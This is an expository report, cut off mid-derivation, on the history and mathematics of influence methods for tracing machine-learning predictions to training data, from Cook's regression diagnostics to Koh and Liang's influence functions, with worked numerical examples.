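# Tracing Model Predictions to Training Data: The Origins and Early Uses of Influence Methods

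## Why researchers wanted to trace predictions back to training data

Influence methods score each example in a machine learning model's training set by its effect on the trained model. Someone who wants to know why a classifier called a photograph a fish can use the scores to find the training photographs that most influenced that answer. The idea dates back to at least the 1970s, when the statistician R. Dennis Cook studied how deleting a single observation changes a regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the surge of later methods to that paper.

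### Training sets, losses and parameters

Most of the early work concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from worked examples. A training example is a pair $z = (x, y)$, where $x$ is an input (a photograph, an email, a patient's record) and $y$ is the target, the answer the model should give. In classification, the target is one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". In regression, it is a number, such as the price of a house. The training set consists of $n$ such pairs, $z_1, \ldots, z_n$. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, which are collectively written as $\theta$. A simple regression may have ten parameters, and a neural network has millions or more.

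The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$ when its parameters are $\theta$. For regression the usual choice is the squared difference between target and prediction. For classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training means looking for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

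$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{L(z_1, \theta) + L(z_2, \theta) + \cdots + L(z_n, \theta)}{n}.$$

For some simple models, a computer can find this minimum almost exactly. Training a neural network relies instead on the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The training program starts from random parameters, computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The starting parameters and the order of the batches both depend on a random seed, so a different seed generally yields different parameters from the same data.

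A test example, $z_{\text{test}}$, is an input with its label whose prediction somebody wants to explain. Normally it lies outside the training set.

### What existing explanations left out

By 2017, researchers had several ways to explain a single prediction. LIME, a method from 2016, fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour near one input, and a person then reads the linear model's coefficients. Saliency maps colour each pixel of an image according to the gradient of the model's output with respect to that pixel. Other methods cover up part of the input and record how the prediction changes. All of these methods take the fitted parameters as given. Koh and Liang objected that such work explains predictions in terms of the model, and asked instead, "how can we explain where the model came from?" They answered by tracing the prediction back through the learning algorithm to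 the training data, from which the parameters derive.

Suppose a spam filter blocks a legitimate email, and LIME attributes the decision to the word "invoice". The filter may weigh that word heavily because the training set contains hundreds of fraudulent invoices, or because somebody labelled a handful of legitimate invoices as spam. The feature-based explanation could be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Mislabelled emails need new labels. If the emails are fraudulent, their labels are already correct, and the filter probably needs more legitimate invoices in its training set.

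Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make this practical argument more generally in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from the University of Tübingen. They write that parameters mean nothing to a human reader, but that people can relabel, remove or add training examples. They also call attribution to training examples "sufficient" because the parameters are built on those examples. This is too strong, because the parameters also depend on the architecture, the optimiser and the random seed, which causes real problems discussed later in this report.

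Koh and Liang also gave broader reasons for wanting explanations. Developers could improve their models, scientists could learn from them, and people could find out why a system took actions that affected them. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, add that a person might contest a decision because it was based on poor data. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) still describes the task as tracing a prediction to its training data, for the sake of interpretability and transparency.

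Methods of this kind are called "dataset-level" because they look for explanations in the training data, though an explanation may cover as little as one prediction about one photograph. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort explanations by whether they score features of the input, training examples, or internal components such as neurons. Given the photograph of the fish, a feature method returns the same photograph with some pixels highlighted, while a dataset-level method returns photographs from the training set, each with a score.

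Zhang and colleagues argue that the underlying techniques are much the same, since one can grey out a patch of pixels or delete a training example and see how the output changes. But deleting a training example takes far more computation, because the model has to be retrained rather than just run once more.

A list of photographs also has a weakness, because it leaves the viewer to work out what about them mattered. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) warn in *Under the Influence* that a training example may score highly because of a feature that tends to appear alongside the one a researcher has in mind.

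### The leave-one-out effect

Koh and Liang made their question precise as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change if a given training example had been absent? (They also considered small alterations to an example.) Write $\hat{\theta}_{-z}$ for the parameters that minimise the loss over every training example except $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on the test example is then

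$$\Delta(z, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta}_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta}),$$

the test loss without $z$ minus the test loss with it. If the difference is positive, removing $z$ made the model worse on the test example, so $z$ had been helping.

The arithmetic is easy to follow for a model with one parameter, $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. With squared loss, the best $\theta$ is the mean of the training targets. If those targets are 2, 3 and 10, then $\hat{\theta} = 5$, and a test example with target 3 has a loss of $(3-5)^2 = 4$.

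| Target removed | New mean | New test loss | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 12.25 | +8.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | +5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 | −3.75 |

The 10 is harmful, as expected. The most helpful example is the 2, even though another training example matches the test target exactly, because the 2 offsets the 10. A leave-one-out effect therefore depends on the rest of the training set and does not measure how closely an example resembles the test example. A harmful example may still be accurate. The same 10 is strongly helpful for a test example with target 9, where removing it raises the loss from 16 to 42.25.

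An influence score estimates this effect and has the same sign, so it is positive for a helpful example and negative for a harmful one. Hammoudeh and Lowd's (2022) survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, lists "proponents" and "opponents", or "excitatory" and "inhibitory" examples, as the other current names. Koh and Liang's own symbol, $\mathcal{I}_{\text{up,loss}}$, has the opposite sign. It is the rate at which the test loss rises as $z$ gets more weight in training, so it is negative for a helpful example, and they put a minus sign in front of it to show helpfulness.

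Mucsányi and colleagues drop the minus sign from the influence formula because readers expect a large positive number for an example that helps a lot, and Sindlinger and colleagues explain their reversal of the sign in a footnote. Differences in sign convention cause confusion. Nguyen and colleagues define the leave-one-out effect so that positive values mean an example is helpful, but they keep Koh and Liang's minus sign in the influence formula. They report negative correlations with two simpler gradient-based scores, which they attribute partly to that sign.

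The label in $z_{\text{test}}$ also affects whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful. Hammoudeh and Lowd allow any label, including a false one. If a two-class model makes a mistake, the training examples that pushed it towards that mistake count as harmful when we measure the loss against the correct label, but as helpful when we measure it against the model's wrong answer.

### Explaining, repairing and valuing

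Koh and Liang proposed using their scores to understand a model's behaviour, debug it, detect errors in the dataset, and construct attacks by altering training images. Later writers often did not distinguish between these uses. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat "data valuation" and "data attribution" as two names for influence analysis, and Zhang and colleagues give valuation as another name for attribution. Three of these uses need to be distinguished because a score can serve one well and another badly.

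Explaining a prediction requires estimating how training examples affected the prediction for one test example. Influence scores succeed at this if the top-ranked training examples did change that prediction, which only some form of retraining can confirm.

Researchers can look for faults in a dataset without starting from a prediction. They rank suspicious examples for a person to check, and a good ranking puts the faulty ones near the top. This does not strictly require accurate estimates of leave-one-out effects. Mucsányi and colleagues make this point about a comparison in which a crude method, based on random projections of the gradients, found mislabelled handwritten digits slightly better than a more careful approximation to the influence formula.

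Measuring a training example's worth means measuring how much it contributes to a model's general performance, perhaps to pay whoever supplied it. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that with most methods, researchers can do this by adding up the example's scores over many test examples. Large positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum, so an example that strongly affects a few predictions may look worthless overall.

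Leave-one-out effects are also an awkward basis for paying data suppliers. If two suppliers provide the same rare record, removing either copy may change little, because the other remains. More generally, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that removing a related group of records often has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Deng and colleagues now treat the "data economy" as a separate application from selecting training data and tracing the source of a fact.

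### Why nobody simply retrains

Applying the definition directly means training one model on all the data, then another with each example left out. For $n$ examples, Hammoudeh and Lowd count $n + 1$ models. If training is deterministic and the average loss has a single lowest point, this procedure gives every leave-one-out effect exactly.

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every example in a training set of 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, takes 50,001 training runs. At one hour per run, that is about 5.7 years on one machine. The runs are independent, so they can be split across many machines. Saving all the resulting models makes it possible to explain further test examples without more training, but with ten million parameters at four bytes each, the models fill about two terabytes. Sindlinger and colleagues call direct computation infeasible at the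 scale of current language models, though the leave-one-out effect is still the stated target of the method they test. Koh and Liang avoided the retraining by estimating the effect from derivatives of the one model already trained.

The count of 50,001 also holds only if a single retraining gives a definite answer, which it does not for neural networks. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output of a retrained model as an expected value plus noise from sources such as initialisation and data order. The difference between a run with an example and a run without it therefore contains this noise as well as the example's effect. The usual remedy is to average the difference over many random seeds, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) calls this average the expected leave-one-out effect. By the figures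 in Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

*LoRIF* (2026) illustrates how many training runs it can take to measure the effect of removing individual examples. Its experiment used 1,024 short training sequences and GPT-2 small, a language model that was modest even in 2019. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 more that each left out a different sequence. This took 2,550 runs and tested fewer than 5% of the sequences. Testing every example in a set of 50,000 with the same number of seeds would take about 2.5 million runs.

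Nguyen and colleagues studied how badly the noise obscures the effect of a single example. They kept the datasets tiny so they could examine every pair of training and test examples. One had 150 training and 900 test images from three classes of handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They trained small image networks with and without each training example, from ten random initialisations, and kept five late snapshots of every run. They then tested whether the leave-one-out effect could be distinguished from the noise. The p-value of such a test is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect were zero, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

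The average was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. Pure noise would give about 0.5 in a well-calibrated test, so the average CIFAR-10 pair shows no sign of an effect. When the initial parameters were fixed and only the batches were shuffled, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so initialisation was the larger source of noise. The pairs varied widely, however. In most of the experiments some pairs had a stable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues advised trusting influence scores only for such pairs.

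An effect too small to detect in a few dozen training runs may still exist. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment with a small network trained on a dataset about concrete. The distributions of outputs after removing different single examples were so alike that predicted and actual results barely correlated. With a very large number of seeds, however, the predicted and actual averages did correlate. At least in this small case, single examples had predictable effects on the average outcome of training, but those effects were easy to miss in any one retrained model.

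## Deleting one case at a time: influence in regression before machine learning

In the 1970s, a statistician who fitted a regression usually wanted to learn how one quantity depends on others, such as how savings depend on income or whether seeding clouds brings rain. The standard method, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between targets and predictions. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so a few odd rows of data can determine the result. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of those few rows more accurately than the overall relationships between the variables. They wanted analysts to find the influential "cases", as statisticians call the training examples of a regression, and then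 decide how useful they were. Their example was a cloud-seeding experiment in Florida. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, had already developed similar diagnostics and tried them on a model of savings rates across countries.

This work mostly concerned the fitted regression as a whole, and only occasionally a single prediction. Like the leave-one-out effect, it was based on what the fit would have been without a given case. For linear regression, you can calculate this exactly for every case from one fit to the full data.

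### The hat matrix and leverage

Take $n$ cases and $p$ coefficients, counting the intercept. The matrix $X$ has one row per case, which holds a 1 for the intercept followed by the inputs, and the vector $y$ holds the targets. Statisticians usually write the coefficients as $\beta$ instead of $\theta$. The least-squares coefficients and the fitted values are

$$\hat{\beta} = (X^T X)^{-1} X^T y, \qquad \hat{y} = X\hat{\beta} = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^T X)^{-1}X^T.$$

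$H$ is called the hat matrix because it maps the targets $y$ to the fitted values $\hat{y}$. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the targets, and $H$ contains the weights. Its $i$-th diagonal entry, $h_i$, is the leverage of case $i$. Raising the target of case $i$ by one unit and refitting raises the fitted value for that case by $h_i$ units. Leverage depends only on the inputs. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the cases add up to $p$.

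For a straight line through points $(x_i, y_i)$, the formula reduces to

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2},$$

so leverage grows with distance from the average input $\bar{x}$. A point at the far end of the range has few neighbours to hold the line in place. With several inputs, a case can also have high leverage because of an unusual combination. In a dataset of heights and weights, a tall and very light person may stand out even though many people are as tall and many are as light.

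Five points show how this works: (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), (4, 8) and (5, 1). The first four lie on the line $y = 2x$ and the fifth is far below it. Least squares fits $\hat{y} = 3.6 + 0.2x$ to all five, which is nearly flat. The residual $e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$ is the target minus the fitted value.

| Case | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3.8 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 4.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
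| (3, 6) | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| (4, 8) | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| (5, 1) | 4.6 | −3.6 | 0.6 |

Someone who looked only at the residuals would find the last two cases equally suspicious, since both miss the line by 3.6.

### What happens when one case goes

Write $\hat{\beta}_{(i)}$ for the coefficients that least squares gives when case $i$ is absent, and $x_i$ for that case's row of $X$, written as a column. Then

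$$\hat{\beta} - \hat{\beta}_{(i)} = \frac{(X^T X)^{-1} x_i \, e_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

This identity holds exactly unless $h_i = 1$. When $h_i = 1$, one coefficient is used entirely to fit that case, and the remaining data cannot determine all $p$ coefficients.

For the fifth point, $(X^T X)^{-1}x_i$ is −0.4 for the intercept and 0.2 for the slope. Multiplying by $-3.6/0.4 = -9$ gives differences of 3.6 and −1.8. Without the point, the intercept is $3.6 - 3.6 = 0$ and the slope is $0.2 + 1.8 = 2$, which gives the line through the other four points. The prediction at $x = 5$ moves from 4.6 to 10.

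Dividing by $1 - h_i$ corrects for the case's pull on the line. The result, $e_i/(1 - h_i)$, is the error the model would make on case $i$ if it were fitted without that case. This error is −9 for the fifth point and only about 5.1 for the fourth, although their ordinary residuals are the same size. A high-leverage case pulls the line towards itself, so its ordinary residual can be small even when this error is large.

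### Cook's distance

The deletion formula produces $p$ numbers for each case, one per coefficient, but an analyst with many cases wants a single number for each. Summing the squared changes in the coefficients would be a poor choice because the sum would depend on the units. If an economist records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, its coefficient becomes a thousand times larger, and so does any change in it.

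Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured the change against the uncertainty of the coefficients instead:

$$D_i = \frac{(\hat{\beta}_{(i)} - \hat{\beta})^T X^T X (\hat{\beta}_{(i)} - \hat{\beta})}{p\, s^2}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\sum_j e_j^2}{n - p}.$$

Here $s^2$ estimates the variance of the noise in the targets. The numerator is the sum of squared changes in all $n$ fitted values. For the fifth point, the fitted values change by 1.8, 0, 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4, whose squares add up to 48.6. Since $s^2 = 32.4/3 = 10.8$ and $p = 2$, Cook's distance is $48.6/21.6 = 2.25$. For the fourth point, Cook's distance is about 0.37, roughly a sixth as much.

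Cook chose this scaling because the same expression defines a confidence region, the set of coefficient values that the data do not rule out at a given level. The region is an ellipsoid around $\hat{\beta}$ whose size depends on the $F$ distribution with $p$ and $n - p$ degrees of freedom. Cook's distance therefore measures how far the coefficients move, relative to this region, when a case is deleted. Deleting the fifth point moves them to the edge of the 75% region, and deleting the fourth moves them to the edge of the 28% region. For an uncomplicated analysis, Cook wanted the coefficients to stay well inside about the 10% region whichever case was deleted. He meant the percentages as a yardstick, not as a significance test. A common later rule of thumb, from Cook and Weisberg's book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), is to look closely at any case with a distance above 1.

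Cook's distance also has a form that needs no deletion at all:

$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p} \cdot \frac{h_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e_i}{s\sqrt{1 - h_i}}.$$

The studentised residual $t_i$ is the residual divided by its own standard error, and measures how badly the case fits. The other factor measures how much the case can pull the line. Before 1977, an analyst had to weigh these two numbers by eye for every case. Cook illustrated the difficulty with four imaginary cases whose studentised residuals are 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20, and whose leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All four matter equally. In a regression with 27 cases and three coefficients, removing any one of them would move the estimate to the edge of the 95% region. But an analyst could reject only the last two as outliers in the target, and would have to look at the inputs of the first two to find out why they matter.

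Cook also tried the measure on a well-known economic dataset, compiled by Longley, that relates employment in 1947–1962 to six other variables. The year 1956 has the largest studentised residual and 1962 has the highest leverage, but 1951 has the largest distance, 0.61. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. This is a plausible explanation for an unusual year, but the calculation doesn't show why a case is influential.

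A case with a large distance can still be correct. If the five points record plant growth at five doses of fertiliser, the fifth may be the most valuable, because it shows that the highest dose poisons the plant. The mistake would be fitting a straight line to these data. An analyst who deleted the fifth point would get a line that closely fits the other four, and a recommendation that could harm the plants.

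### DFFITS and the effect on a prediction

Belsley, Kuh and Welsch's book *Regression Diagnostics* (1980) popularised a related measure, DFFITS, short for "difference in fits". It takes the change in a case's own fitted value and divides it by an estimate of that value's standard error:

$$\text{DFFITS}_i = \frac{\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_{i(i)}}{s_{(i)}\sqrt{h_i}}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_{i(i)}$ is the prediction for case $i$ from the regression fitted without that case, and $s_{(i)}$ is the noise estimate from that regression. The usual advice is to examine cases whose DFFITS exceeds $2\sqrt{p/n}$ in absolute value, a threshold of about 1.26 for the five points.

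| Case deleted | Prediction at its own $x$, before and after | DFFITS | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3.8, 6.5 | −1.00 | 0.56 |
| (2, 4) | 4.0, 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 6) | 4.2, 3.75 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| (4, 8) | 4.4, 2.86 | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| (5, 1) | 4.6, 10 | infinite | 2.25 |

The infinite value arises because the other four points lie exactly on a line, so the noise estimate without the fifth is zero. After the fifth point, Cook's distance ranks the first point highest, while DFFITS ranks the fourth highest because deleting it lowers the noise estimate more. In ordinary datasets, the two measures usually identify the same cases.

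Neither measure concerns an outside test example, but Cook did propose an extension that comes close. For any input $z$, he compared the prediction with and without case $i$:

$$D_i(z) = \frac{(z^T\hat{\beta} - z^T\hat{\beta}_{(i)})^2}{s^2 \, z^T (X^T X)^{-1} z}.$$

He then showed that this value never exceeds $p D_i$, and equals it when $z$ is the case's own input. In the example, the value for the fifth point is 4.5 for the prediction at $x = 5$ and 0.5 for the one at $x = 1$. If the value is negligible at the case's own input, the case's effect on any other prediction is therefore negligible too.

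Because $D_i(z)$ involves squaring, it cannot distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. The fifth point is harmful for a test example at $x = 5$ with target 9 and helpful for one with target 2, but $D_i(z)$ is 4.5 for both.

### Outliers that hide one another

Deleting one case at a time can miss bad cases that come in groups. Suppose the fifth point appears twice, perhaps because a faulty reading was entered twice. The fitted line now slopes downwards, $\hat{y} = 4.5 - 0.25x$, and each copy has a residual of only −2.25. Deleting one copy raises the prediction at $x = 5$ from 3.25 to only 4.6, because the other copy still pulls the fitted line down, while deleting both raises it to 10.

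Cook's distance is 0.24 for each copy, compared with 2.25 for the single bad point, an effect statisticians call masking. Two correct points now have the highest scores, (1, 2) at 0.80 and (4, 8) at 0.31, so an analyst who deleted points in order of score would remove them first. Statisticians call this second effect swamping.

Adding up the effects of single deletions underestimates the effect of deleting both copies. Deleting either copy alone changes the prediction at $x = 5$ by 1.35, which gives a sum of 2.7, but deleting both changes it by 6.75. This is a small, exact example of the underestimation that Hammoudeh and Lowd reported for groups of related training examples.

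There is also an exact formula for deleting a group. It replaces $1 - h_i$ with a small matrix that contains the leverages of the group's members and the weights that link them. It is hard to know which group to delete. A computer can check the 276 pairs and 2,024 triples in a dataset of 24 cases, but 50,000 cases have about 1.25 billion pairs. Cook and Weisberg included groups in their methods for this reason. Other statisticians turned to robust regression, in which they first looked for a line that fit the majority of the data well and then measured every case against it, so that a minority of bad cases was less likely to go unnoticed.

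### Changing a weight instead of deleting a case

Meanwhile, other statisticians had used calculus to study influence. The jackknife, an older technique, measures how uncertain an estimate is by recomputing it with each observation left out in turn. In a 1972 memorandum called *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Louis Jaeckel reduced the weight of each observation by an infinitesimal amount instead of removing it, so that its effect could be calculated as a derivative at one fit rather than as a difference between two fits.

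The five points show what the derivative captures. Give the fifth point a weight $w$ in the sum of squares and leave the others at 1. The prediction at $x = 5$ is then

$$1 + \frac{3.6}{1 - 0.6(1 - w)},$$

which equals 4.6 at full weight and 10 at zero weight. Near full weight, the prediction rises by 2.16 per unit of weight removed. For a reduction of a tenth, this rate predicts 4.82, and the true value is 4.83. Extended all the way to deletion, it predicts 6.76 instead of 10. In linear regression, the derivative always gives the exact change multiplied by $1 - h_i$, here 0.4. It gets the direction right and understates the size, most of all for the high-leverage cases that an analyst most needs to find.

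In a large dataset the error is usually small. Leverages add up to $p$, the number of coefficients, so with a million cases and a hundred coefficients the average leverage is 0.0001. For a typical case, the effect estimated from the derivative is then almost identical to the actual effect of deleting the case.

Frank Hampel made the derivative a general tool in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). He treated an estimate as a function $T$ of the distribution $F$ from which the data come, and asked what happens when a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of that distribution moves to a single point $x$:

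$$\text{IC}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta_x$ is the distribution that always produces $x$. Statisticians now usually say "influence function" for this curve. For the mean, it is $x$ minus the mean, which grows without limit, so one wild value can shift the mean as far as it likes. The influence function of the median is bounded. Beyond the middle of the data, moving a value further out has no additional effect. Hampel used such curves to judge and design estimators, and wanted to know how badly contamination could upset a method. The regression statisticians evaluated the same kind of curve on the data in hand, to see which actual cases were upsetting the fit.

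Daryl Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981) carried the deletion measures over to classification. Logistic regression predicts the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that case $i$ belongs to one of two classes, and no formula gives its coefficients directly. Software finds them by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems, in which each case has weight $v_i = \hat{p}_i(1 - \hat{p}_i)$. After the last step, the fit is equivalent to a linear regression with rescaled inputs and residuals, so Pregibon could apply the linear formulas to it. With $V$ as the diagonal matrix of the weights,

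$$\hat{\beta} - \hat{\beta}_{(i)} \approx \frac{(X^T V X)^{-1} x_i (y_i - \hat{p}_i)}{1 - h_i},$$

where $h_i$ now comes from the rescaled inputs. The result is approximate because deleting a case also changes the probabilities, and therefore the weights, of all the others. The formula takes the first step towards the new solution and stops there. The matrix $X^T V X$ contains the second derivatives of the summed loss, and a matrix of second derivatives takes the same place in the formula for other losses, including those of neural networks.

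Cook's *Assessment of Local Influence* (1986) extended influence analysis from deleting cases to making small changes to them. An analyst can change the weights, targets or inputs of many cases at once and find the combination of small changes that affects the fit most. Because the cases change together, the method can reveal some influential groups that single deletions miss. Koh and Liang later asked a similar question about small alterations to a training example.

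### From two dozen cases to two million

The datasets in this literature were tiny by later standards. Koh and Liang pointed to the 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg, which used 24 cases and 10 coefficients. An analyst can inspect every row of a dataset that small, and a computer can instantly refit the regression with any one row removed. The formulas were still useful because they separate misfit from leverage, which helps explain why a case matters.

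Machine-learning researchers first took up influence functions to study robustness. Christmann and Steinwart (2004) examined kernel classifiers, which compare a new input with the training inputs using a similarity measure called a kernel. They worked out conditions under which the influence function exists and stays bounded, which limits the effect of any single training example, however extreme. Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens (2008) used influence functions to approximate the leave-one-out error of kernel regression, which let them choose the method's settings without refitting the model for every deleted case. Both groups were studying how a learning method behaves, not trying to explain individual predictions through the training data.

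In *Influence Sketching* (2016), Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues returned to Cook's original purpose of showing an analyst which cases to examine. They worked at Cylance, a security company, and had a training set of 2,342,274 Windows programs with 98,450 features each. An automatic system had labelled each program clean or malicious by checking it against known malware signatures. Human experts could review only a few of the programs, so the team used influence to decide which ones the experts should review first.

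Refitting the model without each program would have required over two million fits of perhaps an hour each. Pregibon's version of Cook's distance avoids the refitting but requires inverting a matrix with 98,450 rows and columns. To shrink that matrix, Wojnowicz and colleagues compressed the features to 5,000 by multiplying the data by a random matrix made up mostly of zeros. The hat matrix depends only on the space spanned by the data's columns, so the leverages barely change if the compressed columns span nearly the same space. Scoring all the programs took about an hour and a half on one large rented machine, and two runs with different random matrices produced scores with a correlation of 0.9995.

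Their formula mistakenly multiplies the squared residual by $h_i/(1 - h_i)$. That factor is correct for studentised residuals, but they used residuals that were not corrected for leverage, which require $h_i/(1 - h_i)^2$. In the five-point example, the mistake would put the fifth point ahead of the fourth by 3.5 to 1 instead of about 6 to 1. The average leverage among the programs is only about 0.002, so few scores can have changed much, though the order of the highest-leverage programs may be wrong.

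To test the scores, Wojnowicz and colleagues deleted programs from the training set, retrained the model and measured its accuracy on 562,066 other programs. A logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients reached 99.47% accuracy when trained on the full set. Accuracy was 99.45% after they deleted a random 230,000 programs, about a tenth of the set, but fell to 90.24% when they instead deleted the 230,000 with the highest scores. They ignored the penalty when computing the scores, and acknowledged that this could in theory seriously distort them.

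This is good evidence that the high-scoring programs matter as a group, but much weaker evidence about individual programs. Deleting only the top 23 programs moved the coefficients by a total of 4,646, compared with 4,486 for 23 random programs. Deleting 23,000 random programs moved them by 4,979, hardly more than deleting 23, which suggests that most of the movement in the smallest test was noise from refitting.

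Wojnowicz and colleagues also found signs that influential programs were more likely to have wrong labels. Among the 23,000 highest-scoring programs, the model's prediction differed from the label 133 times, and in every case the model classified a program labelled clean as malicious. Wrong labels would produce this pattern, because signature checks seldom flag a clean program but often miss new malware. The researchers also had vendor reputation ratings for 150,751 of the programs labelled clean. Only 5.3% of the 151 most influential came from highly trusted vendors, compared with 31.3% of those outside the top few hundred. Influence separated trusted from untrusted labels better than the squared residual did. However, a vendor's reputation is only indirect evidence about a label, and obscure vendors may write unusual programs, which would have high leverage even with correct labels.

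Deleting influential programs hurt the model, even though such programs are often mislabelled. The model agreed with the labels of 99.4% of the 23,000 most influential, so most of them were probably useful examples of unusual software. The test labels also came from the same automatic system, so, as Wojnowicz and colleagues noted, a model that stops reproducing the system's mistakes can lose measured accuracy while its real accuracy improves.

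As the most direct check, Wojnowicz and colleagues inspected the ten most influential programs on which model and label disagreed. All ten were labelled clean, but they judged eight to be malicious or at least dubious. One was a bulk mailer that sent email through a network of hijacked computers. Another was a video editor infected with a worm, which had passed the scans of four antivirus companies. The other two programs, a printer driver and an installer for encryption software, were legitimate. The model was wrong about these, and they suggested that it might need new features to recognise such programs. They did not inspect disagreements with low influence for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the influence scores and how much from checking programs on which model and label disagreed.

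## Influence functions: the formula and its computation

The exact deletion formulas rely on the form of least squares. The Cylance team could extend them to logistic regression on two million programs only because that model behaves like a weighted linear regression near its solution. Neural networks have no such form, so Koh and Liang started from the infinitesimal change in weight that Jaeckel and Hampel had studied. This approach requires only derivatives of the loss, which software can compute for almost any model, and a short derivation then gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect on one test example.

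### From extra weight to test loss

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss. If one training example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters become

$$\hat{\theta}_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$, $\hat{\theta}_\epsilon$ is the ordinary fitted model. At $\epsilon = -1/n$, the extra term cancels $z$'s contribution to the average, which removes $z$ from training. The derivation gives the rate at which $\hat{\theta}_\epsilon$ changes with $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$.

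The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat{\theta}_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta}_\epsilon) = 0.$$

We don't know these gradients at the new parameters, but we can compute them at the old ones. This step needs a loss with two derivatives. For a small change $\Delta = \hat{\theta}_\epsilon - \hat{\theta}$, each gradient is then roughly its old value plus its matrix of second derivatives times $\Delta$:

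$$\big[\nabla R(\hat{\theta}) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})\big] + \big[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat{\theta})\big]\Delta \approx 0,$$

where $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat{\theta})$ is the Hessian of the average training loss.

Two terms now disappear. The gradient $\nabla R(\hat{\theta})$ is zero, provided that training really did reach a minimum. The term $\epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat{\theta})\Delta$ multiplies two small quantities, so it becomes negligible as $\epsilon$ shrinks. This leaves $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})$, and solving for $\Delta$ requires an invertible $H$. Koh and Liang assume here that the average loss is strictly convex and that $H$ is positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence function for the parameters:

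$$\frac{d\hat{\theta}_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat{\theta}).$$

By the chain rule, the test loss changes at the rate $-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta})^T H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})$, which is the quantity Koh and Liang call $\mathcal{I}_{\text{up,loss}}$. Multiplying by $\epsilon = -1/n$ turns the rate into an estimate of what removal would do:

$$\text{score}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta})^T H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta}).$$

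The two minus signs cancel, so a helpful example has a positive score. The rate is exact at $\epsilon = 0$, and the approximation comes from assuming that it stays constant from there to $-1/n$.

### What each factor does

Logistic regression makes the three factors easy to see. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model give it the probability $\sigma(y\theta^T x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The score is then

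$$\frac{1}{n}\; y\, y_{\text{test}} \cdot \sigma(-y\theta^T x) \cdot \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^T x_{\text{test}}) \cdot x_{\text{test}}^T H^{-1} x.$$

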